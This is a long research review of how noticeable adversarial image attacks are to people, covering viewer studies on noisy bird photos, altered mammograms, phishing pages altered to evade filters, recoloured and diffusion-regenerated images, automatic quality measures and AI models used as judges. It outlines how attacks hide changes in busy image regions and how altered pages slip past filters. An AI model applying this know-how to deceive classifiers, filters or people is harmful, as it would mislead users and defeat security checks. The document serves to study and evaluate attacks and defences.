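The user of an upscaler also has a simpler image, the small original, which an attacker who tampers only with the upscaler's weights cannot change. The user can enlarge it by bicubic interpolation, which has no trained weights, and run the classifier on both this version and the upscaler's. If the classifier labels the bicubic version "war plane" and the upscaler's version "trailer truck", the upscaler caused the change, and the user can see which label is right by looking at the picture. A clean upscaler also changes some labels, often by correcting them, so the user would first have to measure how often a trusted upscaler changes labels.

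## 330 people looking for noise in photographs of birds

A defence that makes an attacker use stronger noise protects the user only if somebody can see that noise. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how strong the noise has to be for people to see it. They recruited 330 people online, showed each of them 50 pictures of birds, and asked whether someone had altered each picture.

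The 50 pictures were ten photographs, each shown in a clean version and four with adversarial noise, at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Each noise level therefore received about 3,300 answers. The table shows the results alongside the accuracy of ResNet50, which Redgrave and Czajka trained to distinguish 200 bird species. They trained it once in the ordinary way and once with a standard method that makes a classifier more resistant to noise.

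| Noise budget | Viewers who noticed | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 73.7% | 34.6% |
| 1/255 | few | 0.15% | 27.8% |
| 2/255 | a minority | 0% | 22.2% |
| 4/255 | a majority | 0% | 13.4% |
| 8/255 | over 80% | 0% | 4.6% |

Noise of a single brightness step cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy to about 0.15%, and people rarely saw it. The accuracy of a second ordinary classifier, DenseNet121, also fell, from 76.9% to 0.05%. An attacker who faces such a classifier has no reason to use stronger noise.

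Researchers most often test defences against noise of up to 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that noise this strong may be too noticeable to count as a successful attack. Most of these viewers also noticed noise within 4/255, which cannot lower PSNR below 36.1 dB. This is evidence against the rule, cited by Choi and colleagues, that two images look identical when PSNR is above 30 dB.

Detection rates are hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms on clean pictures. Four out of five pictures in this test contained noise, so a person who answered "altered" every time would have been right 80% of the time and would have caught everything at 8/255. But people seldom answered "altered" for noise of 1/255, and those pictures look almost the same as clean ones, so false alarms were probably uncommon too. In a much smaller test in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight viewers wrongly flagged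 8.5% of clean images and caught 80.8% and 88.5% of the images from two attacks that add noise to pixels.

### What the viewers had that users lack

Before they started, the participants saw two pairs of pictures, each with a clean picture next to a noisy one. The noise was 8/255 in the first pair and 1/255 in the second. The participants knew that some pictures contained noise and roughly what it looked like. They also saw each photograph five times, so someone who remembered a smooth patch of sky behind a bird could recognise speckle in another version of it.

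Ordinary users have none of this help, and they look at a picture to see the bird, so they would probably notice less, perhaps much less. Redgrave and Czajka write that even untrained people could identify the cause of most errors at 8/255, but this goes further than their evidence, because their participants had just had a short lesson. An operator who has never heard of adversarial noise might see the same speckle and think the camera caused it.

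The survey could understate how noticeable the noise is. People who answer online surveys may hurry through 50 pictures or use a small screen, and an analyst who enlarges one suspicious picture could see more than they did.

### How hardening makes an attack easier to see

The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which it learns from attacked pictures. At each step, the training procedure looks for the noise that does the most damage to the classifier as it currently stands, adds that noise to a picture and adjusts the classifier towards the right label. The weights θ solve

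minimise over θ the average of [max over δ of L(C(x + δ), y)], with no value of δ larger than ε.

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the noise and C the classifier. L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The maximum represents the attacker's best choice of noise within the noise budget, and the minimisation represents the defender's response.

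After this training, noise of 1/255 overturned only about 20% of the labels that ResNet50 got right on clean pictures, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary version. Noise of 2/255 overturned 36%, 4/255 overturned 61% and 8/255 overturned 87%. To overturn most of the correct labels, an attacker now needs noise strong enough that most of the forewarned viewers noticed something.

The viewing figures may not apply exactly to hardened classifiers. Yin and colleagues found that noise made against a hardened classifier tends to be coarser. Coarser noise is easier to see, so hardening may make attacks somewhat more noticeable than the table suggests.

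Hardening raised the ResNet50's error rate on clean photographs of birds from 26% to 65%. If an attacker adds noise of 1/255 to some of a user's pictures, the hardened classifier labels more of the whole set correctly than the ordinary one only when the attacker alters more than 59% of them. Few users face attacks on that scale, but a user who cares mainly about the few pictures an attacker would choose might still prefer the hardened classifier.

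Newer methods sacrifice less accuracy on clean images. Friendly adversarial training, which uses noise only just strong enough to cause an error, left ResNet50 with 53.2% accuracy on clean images of birds, 44.0% with noise at 1/255 and 5.6% at 8/255. It beat the conventional method on all three and lowered the break-even share to 32%. Redgrave and Czajka's method keeps noise out of the informative parts of each picture during training. When those parts were marked by human-drawn outlines of the birds, it scored 52.3%, 42.7% and 5.0%, slightly below the friendly method.

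The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the task. Telling 200 species apart relies on small details of plumage, which noise easily disturbs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes, conventional hardening lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet18, a smaller network, from 91.7% to 74.4%.

An attacker without access to the model also needs more than a single step of noise. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes noise computed on public models and used against commercial ones that answer questions about pictures. The attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 13% of the time at 4/255, 44% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255.

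### Visibility at the same noise budget

An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), also gives figures for each budget. Shah, Jain and colleagues attacked programs that locate a person's joints in a picture. They showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, always with the original on the left and the noisy version on the right. People rated each pair 1 for no visible difference, 2 for a visible difference or 3 for an annoying one.

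The team fitted a normal curve to the ratings and used it to estimate how often people would see a difference. Several of these estimates are too low to fit the team's own averages. An average of 1.44 requires at least 22% of the ratings to be above 1, even if every one of those was a 3, and allows at most 44%. The same arithmetic gives a range for each budget:

| Noise budget | Average rating | Published estimate of people who see a difference | Range the average allows |
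|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.14 | 1% | 7–14% |
| 2/255 | 1.15 | 1% | 8–15% |
| 4/255 | 1.44 | 17% | 22–44% |
| 8/255 | 1.96 | 48% | 48–96% |
| 16/255 | 2.54 | 78% | 77–100% |

The published estimates seem to count only the part of the curve above 2, which leaves out many people who gave a rating of exactly 2. If we use the ranges instead, the two studies agree fairly well. Both found that few people see one or two steps of noise. They differ at 4/255, which most of the bird viewers noticed but fewer than half of the other study's viewers did, even though the latter had the original beside the altered image.

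Other results at 8/255 are lower. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to photographs of faces so that image generators cannot learn to imitate them. Viewers were right 60.8% of the time, not far above guessing, and accuracy varied a lot between viewers. In the work on commercial models, people judged 50 single images, knowing that some had noise. They flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

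So the same budget can produce noise that over 80% of viewers notice or noise that about a quarter notice. This is partly because a budget limits how much each pixel can change, but an attack doesn't have to use the full allowance. With a budget of 16/255, one attack in the comparison of commercial models changed each value by about 15 steps on average, and another by about 8. The pattern of the noise also affects how visible it is. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, 127 people rated the visibility of several attacks, all with a budget of about 13 steps, and one scored much like untouched images.

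Visibility also depends on the material. The election security experts who accepted 16/255 on ballots accepted 64/255 when the attack could change only some of the pixels. A user therefore can't tell from the budget alone whether an attack is visible. Attacks that recolour or regenerate a picture, which 346 viewers rated in another study, have no such budget.

### Noise in the busy parts of a picture

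People notice speckle in a clear sky sooner than in gravel. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, built an attack around this. They scored the neighbourhood of each pixel by its entropy,

S = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of nearby pixels that have a given brightness. A patch of one uniform grey scores 0, and a patch with many equally common brightness levels scores high. Their attack changed only pixels in high-scoring areas. Because it used fewer pixels, it could need larger changes to each of them.

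The team showed 35 people 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and asked whether the two images were identical. A third of the pairs were identical, and people almost always said so. In another third, an ordinary attack had spread noise over all of one image, and people called fewer than half of those pairs identical. When the noise was only in busy areas, they called more than half of the pairs identical.

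Göpfert and colleagues conclude that people do not perceive the hidden changes, although their viewers called these pairs identical significantly less often than pairs with no change. The noise was much harder to see but not invisible. A later attack, *IAP* (2025), also places changes where they are hard to see. In its test, 28 viewers who had all worked with machine learning picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch of noise.

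In an enlarged picture, the upscaler's own errors would also help hide noise in busy areas, because even a clean upscaler makes most of its errors there.

### Radiologists and altered mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested expert viewers: five radiologists who specialise in breast imaging. The team trained networks to insert signs of cancer into healthy mammograms and to remove them from mammograms of patients with cancer. A diagnostic program had classified 363 of the images correctly, but it misclassified 69.1% of them after they were altered. Removing signs of cancer caused an error 95.5% of the time, and inserting them did so 65.5% of the time.

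This is a harder problem for a viewer than faint noise. If noise makes a program report cancer in a healthy breast, a radiologist who reads the image can see that the report is wrong. Here the alteration changes the tissue the radiologist would check, so the image matches the false diagnosis.

The radiologists first looked at 100 images that they knew were real. They then judged another 100 without being told that these were also all real. Three of the five doubted at least 40% of them. Merely asking people to look for fakes can produce many false alarms.

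Next came 436 images, half of them altered. Afterwards the radiologists studied 100 examples that showed a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, and finally they judged 440 new images, again half altered. "Doubted" in the table means that the radiologist did not accept a real image as real:

| Years of experience | Fakes caught, before training | Real images doubted, before | Fakes caught, after training | Real images doubted, after |
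|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

Zhou and colleagues see promise in the training, but only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years caught more fakes but also doubted half of the real images, which looks more like general suspicion than skill. The best performer had only seven years of experience and did not improve with training. Spending longer on the images didn't help much either, since the two who took the most time were among the less accurate.

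Five readers are too few to show what radiologists in general would do, but the study does show that reading mammograms well and spotting fake ones are different skills. The readers also had only the images. In a hospital, they could compare a suspicious mammogram with the patient's earlier ones and the clinical notes, which is closer to having the unaltered original.

### Phishing pages that get past a filter

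Phishing pages imitate the website of a bank or another company to steal passwords. Their makers have to deceive both the filter that blocks such pages and the person who reads them. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether changes that fool the filter help people recognize the page as fake.

They ran two studies with 235 people each. Everyone saw screenshots of 15 pages, seven of them legitimate, and rated how likely each was to be phishing. In the first study, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. In the second, four were pages the team had altered to get past its own filter, and four were real phishing pages that had got past a security company's filter.

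| Type of phishing page | Share that people recognised |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered by adding typing errors | 85% |
| Altered in one of three other ways | 50–56% |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial filter | 63% |

The three other alterations were a row of small images at the bottom of the page, a password that stayed visible as the user typed it, and a new background picture. None made people significantly more suspicious than an unaltered phishing page did. People wrongly rated only 12% to 14% of the legitimate pages as phishing, so the results do not come from people calling every page fake.

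The size of a change did not reliably predict whether people noticed it. They usually noticed a few wrong letters on a page but missed a replaced background. Yuan and colleagues also asked people what had influenced them and analysed the answers that mentioned something specific. For pages with typing errors, 69 of 93 such answers correctly identified the errors. For pages with a new background, only 3 of 89 mentioned it. Another 43 correctly called the page phishing for an unrelated reason, so a person can reject a tampered page without noticing the tampering.

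People who said they often visited a company's website were slightly worse at judging pages that carried its name, possibly because they were overconfident. All the participants knew the study was about phishing, so Yuan and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what users would notice. But the screenshots left out the web address, and seeing it might have helped some people.

Even the typing errors, which most people notice, could be worth it to an attacker if they help pages get past the filter. The team's filter caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, so about 20 in 1,000 would reach a user, and about ten of those would fool the user. Pages with typing errors fooled people only 15% of the time, but 1,000 of them would still fool more users than 1,000 ordinary pages if more than about 7% got past the filter.

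## 346 viewers rating recoloured and regenerated images

Some attacks set no limit on how much each pixel can change. They may turn a white wall green or redraw a whole scene, which changes many pixel values by far more than 16 steps, and they rely on the result looking natural. Hardening a classifier against faint noise may do little to stop these attacks, but people may still notice such large changes.

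In *SCOOTER*, first released in July 2025 and since revised, Dren Fazlija and colleagues tested six of these attacks on 346 people. Three of them recolour a photograph. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture. cAdv gives misleading colour hints to a program that colours photographs. NCF recolours each region, such as a lawn or a wall, with colours common for that kind of region in other photographs.

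The other three attacks rebuild the picture with a diffusion model. DiffAttack changes the model's compressed internal version of the picture while trying to keep the layout in place. ACA searches among similar internal versions for a picture that the classifier gets wrong. AdvPP draws a new picture x with probability proportional to

p_vic(x) × p_dis(x).

The first factor is high when the classifier leans towards a wrong label for x, and the second is high when x keeps the meaning of the original photograph, so AdvPP favours pictures that meet both conditions.

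### How the team chose its viewers

The team recruited people through Prolific, a service that pays volunteers for online studies, and invited only those who said they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. Each person then took a colour-vision test with five dot patterns, and a single mistake disqualified them. Those who passed saw six pairs of pictures and had to pick out the altered one in at least five, which someone guessing would manage 11% of the time. The team had altered these pictures by hand in a photo editor, so participants did not learn from them what a particular attack looks like.

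The main task also contained six attention checks. Three were badly damaged pictures that any attentive person would call modified, and three were pictures with written instructions to choose a certain answer. The team excluded anyone who failed two of the six. For SemAdv, the team invited 128 people, of whom 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the test with pairs, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74.

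Each remaining viewer rated 50 real photographs and 50 pictures altered by one attack. The pictures appeared one at a time in random order, and viewers rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and the same number to altered ones.

These viewers had help that ordinary users lack, as did the people who looked for noise in photographs of birds. The instructions for the 346 viewers showed examples of odd colours, strong noise and unusually sharp edges.

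### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a small study finds that viewers rate real photographs 0.5 points higher than altered ones, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.4. An ordinary statistical test would find no significant difference, because chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The same data would also fit a true gap of more than a full point, which would be obvious to viewers, yet a researcher might report that people cannot see the attack. A study with fewer participants is more likely to miss a real difference in this way and make the attack look better than it is.

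An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the attack is visible, and the researcher has to disprove it. Fazlija and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.2 rating points. If Δ is the average rating of real pictures minus the average rating of altered ones, the researcher has to reject two claims, each at the 5% level: that Δ is above 0.2, and that Δ is below −0.2. In practice, this means that the whole 90% confidence interval,

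measured gap ± about 1.65 × standard error,

has to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Three invented studies show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.16 to 1.16 | no significant difference | fails |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | no significant difference | passes |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 | significant difference | passes |

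Viewers respond to the attack, but so weakly (a gap of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03) that the researcher can treat the pictures as equivalent.

The team based its tolerance on how much ratings of real photographs ordinarily vary between groups of viewers, not on how much suspicion an attacker can risk. It drew 50 million random groups of 50 viewers from its first three experiments, and each group's average rating of the real photographs stayed within 0.2 points of the overall average. The tolerance is fairly strict, because the gap would reach 0.2 if one altered picture in five lost a single point.

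### All six attacks failed

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

The size of the gaps is stronger evidence that the attacks are visible than the failed equivalence tests, because a study with too few viewers would fail those tests too. Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the tolerance, and the data strongly support a gap above 0.2 for every attack.

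The attacks left different signs. NCF often spread striking colours over the whole picture, cAdv added patches of colour, and SemAdv added a greyish tint. DiffAttack made some textures unnaturally smooth and damaged written text. AdvPP sharpened edges and warped backgrounds. ACA produced essentially new pictures, with an abstract version of the main object and little background detail.

The subtler attacks also made people doubt real photographs. Viewers in the AdvPP and ACA experiments rated real photographs lower than other viewers did, and spent more than 8 seconds on each picture, compared with about 6 for the others. The gap between the ratings of real and altered pictures is therefore a better measure than the rating of altered pictures alone. For example, SemAdv's pictures got a slightly higher rating than ACA's, but ACA's viewers were also less sure about the real ones.

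AdvPP's average rating of −0.52 lies between "unsure" and "probably modified", so the attack probably produced some pictures that most people would accept. The equivalence test applies to the attack as a whole, but an attacker who needs only one picture could pick the most convincing.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the classifier did not go along with invisibility to people. Their figures suggest that the two may even conflict. The rank correlation between the attacks' success rates and their gaps is 0.71, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 no relation and −1 opposite orders, so the attacks that fooled the classifier more often also tended to be easier to see. With only six attacks, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 14% of the time.

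### Quality measures that preferred the most visible attack

Many studies of such attacks rely on automatic quality measures instead of viewers. The team computed eight for its own pictures. Seven compare the whole collection of altered pictures with the collection of real ones. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the average and spread of a neural network's internal features in the two collections, and a lower figure means the collections are more alike. The eighth, TOPIQ, compares each altered picture with its original and scores the damage based partly on what the picture shows.

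For each measure, the best of the six attacks received 5 points and the worst received 0, so the highest possible total was 40:

| Attack | Gap seen by viewers | Combined quality score | Fréchet distance | Altered pictures (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 17 | 1,865 | 240 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 11 | 793 | 1,270 |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 21 | 1,329 | 420 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 21 | 696 | 1,340 |
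| cAdv | 2.59 | 19 | 548 | 910 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 31 | 147 | 2,730 |

NCF, the attack that people spotted most easily, came first by a wide margin. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps, came last.

Part of this reversal may come from differences in the number of pictures. Each attack started from the same 2,966 photographs, but the team kept only the altered pictures that fooled the classifier. This left NCF with about 11 times as many as AdvPP, and a small collection can look unlike the real one because it lacks variety. According to *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), a common version of the Fréchet distance is sensitive to sample size when there are few adversarial pictures. In the table, the distance mostly falls as the number of pictures rises, so an attack could get a better quality score just by succeeding more often. A fairer comparison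 would use the same number of pictures for every attack.

That problem doesn't affect measures that score one picture at a time. The team compared 15 of these, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, with the average human rating of each altered picture. TOPIQ agreed best with viewers on four of the six attacks, but the agreement was weak:

| Attack | Rank correlation of TOPIQ with viewers | Ratings per picture (approx.) |
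|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.46 | 9 |
| DiffAttack | 0.27 | 2 |
| ACA | 0.14 | 2 |
| NCF | 0.13 | 2 |
| AdvPP | 0.10 | 10 |
| cAdv | −0.06 | 3 |

A correlation of 0.3 is not much use for judging individual pictures. In only about 60% of pairs from the same attack would the picture with the better TOPIQ score also be the one people rated as more real, compared with 50% by chance.

Many pictures from NCF, DiffAttack and ACA received only one or two human ratings, so their ratings are noisy estimates of what people in general would say. This noise lowers the correlation even for a good measure, but it can't explain the result for AdvPP, whose pictures received about ten ratings each.

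A more basic reason to expect a mismatch is that these measures estimate how far a picture is from its original, while the viewers judged whether it looked untouched. If an attack repaints a wall that fills a third of the picture, changing its pixel values by 60 steps, PSNR falls to 17 dB, but viewers who haven't seen the wall before have no reason to object. If the attack makes changes of the same size to a sign that covers 0.5% of the picture, PSNR stays near 36 dB, but anyone who tries to read the garbled letters will notice.

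Measures that don't need the original image might suit this question better. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) applied five of them to several attacks, including NCF, DiffAttack and ACA. Viewers had rated ACA the best of these three and NCF the worst. NCF also scored worst on all five measures, but ACA scored better than DiffAttack on only two.

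### AI models as judges

Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, rate every picture using much the same instructions and scale as the viewers. Rating 2,966 pictures with GPT-4o cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with 50 people. A rating counted as correct if it was positive for a real photograph or negative for an altered one.

| Pictures | Viewers' average rating | GPT-4o's average rating | GPT-4o correct |
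|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 96% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |

GPT-4o did worst on AdvPP, the attack for which an accurate judge would be most useful. On average, people thought AdvPP's images were probably altered, while GPT-4o leaned towards calling them real.

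The model could still save money as a first check. It accepted 96% of real photographs, so if it rejects most of an attack's images, people will probably notice the changes too, and the researcher needn't pay for a study. If it accepts them, the researcher still needs to test them on viewers.

These results date from mid-2025, and newer models are better at some related tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults. The portraits were real photographs and AI-made versions of them, and the score gave equal weight to both kinds. The best models in June 2026 scored about 87%, close to the 88.5% for people in their twenties. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%.

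Some high-scoring models were biased towards calling images AI-made. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI-made portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made. Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled 68% of the real photographs. A researcher who showed such a model only altered pictures might conclude that an attack was obvious, when the model would have flagged many unaltered pictures too. Subtracting the model's ratings of altered pictures from its ratings of real photographs, as SCOOTER does with people's ratings, would reveal much of this bias.

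Kim and colleagues also ran each model six times, changing the labelled examples provided beforehand. On average, a model's answer changed at least once for about a quarter of the portraits, although some of those changes would have happened with identical examples. A study that uses an AI judge should therefore run it several times.

Other tests are less encouraging. In one *Beyond Generation* (2026) comparison on AI-made faces, GPT-4o gave acceptable answers in 28 of 48 cases, GPT-5 in 31 and Gemini 3 in 37. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance. *REALIS* (2026) found that general-purpose models were much worse at recognising AI-made images when the images were distorted, with their average AUC falling from 0.73 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

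None of these three tests used adversarial pictures. Detecting an AI-generated portrait may take different skills from noticing AdvPP's sharpened edges and warped backgrounds. Newer models might well catch more of AdvPP's pictures than GPT-4o did, but confirming this would require running them on the SCOOTER pictures.

### Whether a hardened classifier made the attacks more visible

The classifier in the six experiments was a ResNet-50 hardened against noise of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose it because faint noise can fool an ordinary ResNet-50, so an attacker would have little reason to recolour or regenerate an image. The choice is reasonable, but a hardened classifier may also force attacks to make larger changes. The team acknowledges that the colours produced by NCF and cAdv were less pronounced in their developers' published examples. The hardened classifier could explain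 this, or the developers may have picked flattering examples.

To test whether the result was specific to this classifier, the team ran the altered pictures through four ordinary classifiers. For each attack, it correlated how real a picture looked to viewers with how many of the four classifiers the picture fooled. The correlations were all close to zero, between −0.16 and 0.08, and the team concludes that visibility does not depend on which classifier is attacked.

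This reply only partly answers the objection. Every picture came from an attack on the hardened classifier, and the team kept only those that fooled it. Their success or failure against other classifiers doesn't show how visible the changes would have been if the attacker had targeted an ordinary one.

The team also tested an attack called GA-DMI-FSA in a seventh experiment with 50 people. It calculates its changes on a group of other classifiers and tries to use the smallest change that works. Only 108 of its pictures, or 3.6%, fooled the hardened ResNet-50. Viewers rated those pictures −0.52 on average and real photographs 0.49, a gap of 1.01, and the attack failed the equivalence test. But the attack's average again covers only pictures that had fooled the hardened classifier, so the same objection applies.

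The seventh attack had both the lowest success rate and the smallest gap. Including it raises the rank correlation between success and visibility to 0.82. A correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The seven attacks are not a random sample, but fooling a hardened classifier appears to trade off against escaping notice.

The results of this last experiment were too imprecise for any attack to pass the equivalence test. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2, so even a measured gap of zero would have had a 90% interval of about −0.35 to 0.35. Viewers still clearly saw a difference, since the measured gap is about five standard errors above zero. Using this test to show that an attack is invisible would take at least three times as many viewers, and probably more pictures.

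*Latent Transfer Attack*, which tested DiffAttack against ordinary classifiers, provides more direct evidence. Its eight viewers called 57% of DiffAttack's pictures original, compared with 91.5% of clean ones. In SCOOTER, DiffAttack's average rating was −1.39, so viewers can have rated at most about a fifth of its pictures "probably real" or "definitely real". The difference fits the idea that hardening the classifier makes the attack easier to see.

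The two studies also presented their pictures differently. The eight viewers saw DiffAttack's pictures mixed with others that had obvious noise, which may have made DiffAttack's changes less noticeable by comparison. SCOOTER's viewers saw 50 pictures from a single attack and could learn its typical flaws. Even so, the eight viewers accepted far fewer of DiffAttack's pictures than clean ones. The hardened classifier may therefore explain part of the gap in SCOOTER, but probably not all of it.

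### Studies without viewers

Researchers still use quality measures to argue that an attack is hard to notice. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports nine, because measures can disagree about adversarial pictures and an attacker can optimise a picture to score well on a particular one. Using several measures is sensible, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. The combined score in SCOOTER used eight measures and still ranked the most visible attack first.

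*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses measures such as SSIM, LPIPS and TOPIQ to argue that its attacks preserve a picture's content and the statistics of natural images. The measures are reasonable evidence for that, but they would be weak evidence that people can't tell the pictures from real ones. The paper also points out that one rival attack creates its pictures from a class label, so comparing them with the clean images means comparing different pictures. ACA's pictures raise a similar problem because they only vaguely resemble their originals.

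Quality measures can still be useful despite SCOOTER's results, since nearly all of the 15 single-picture measures agreed moderately with viewers on SemAdv, which applies one colour shift to the whole picture. How well a measure works evidently depends on the kind of change, so researchers need to check it against human ratings for the kind they are studying. The AdvSR paper reports PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS but no viewer study, and SCOOTER's ratings can't supply that check because its recoloured and rebuilt photographs are too different from AdvSR's enlarged ones.

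Fazlija and colleagues have published their images and ratings so that others can develop a measure closer to human judgement. Attackers could optimise images against that measure too, so researchers would still have to test it periodically with new viewers and new attacks.
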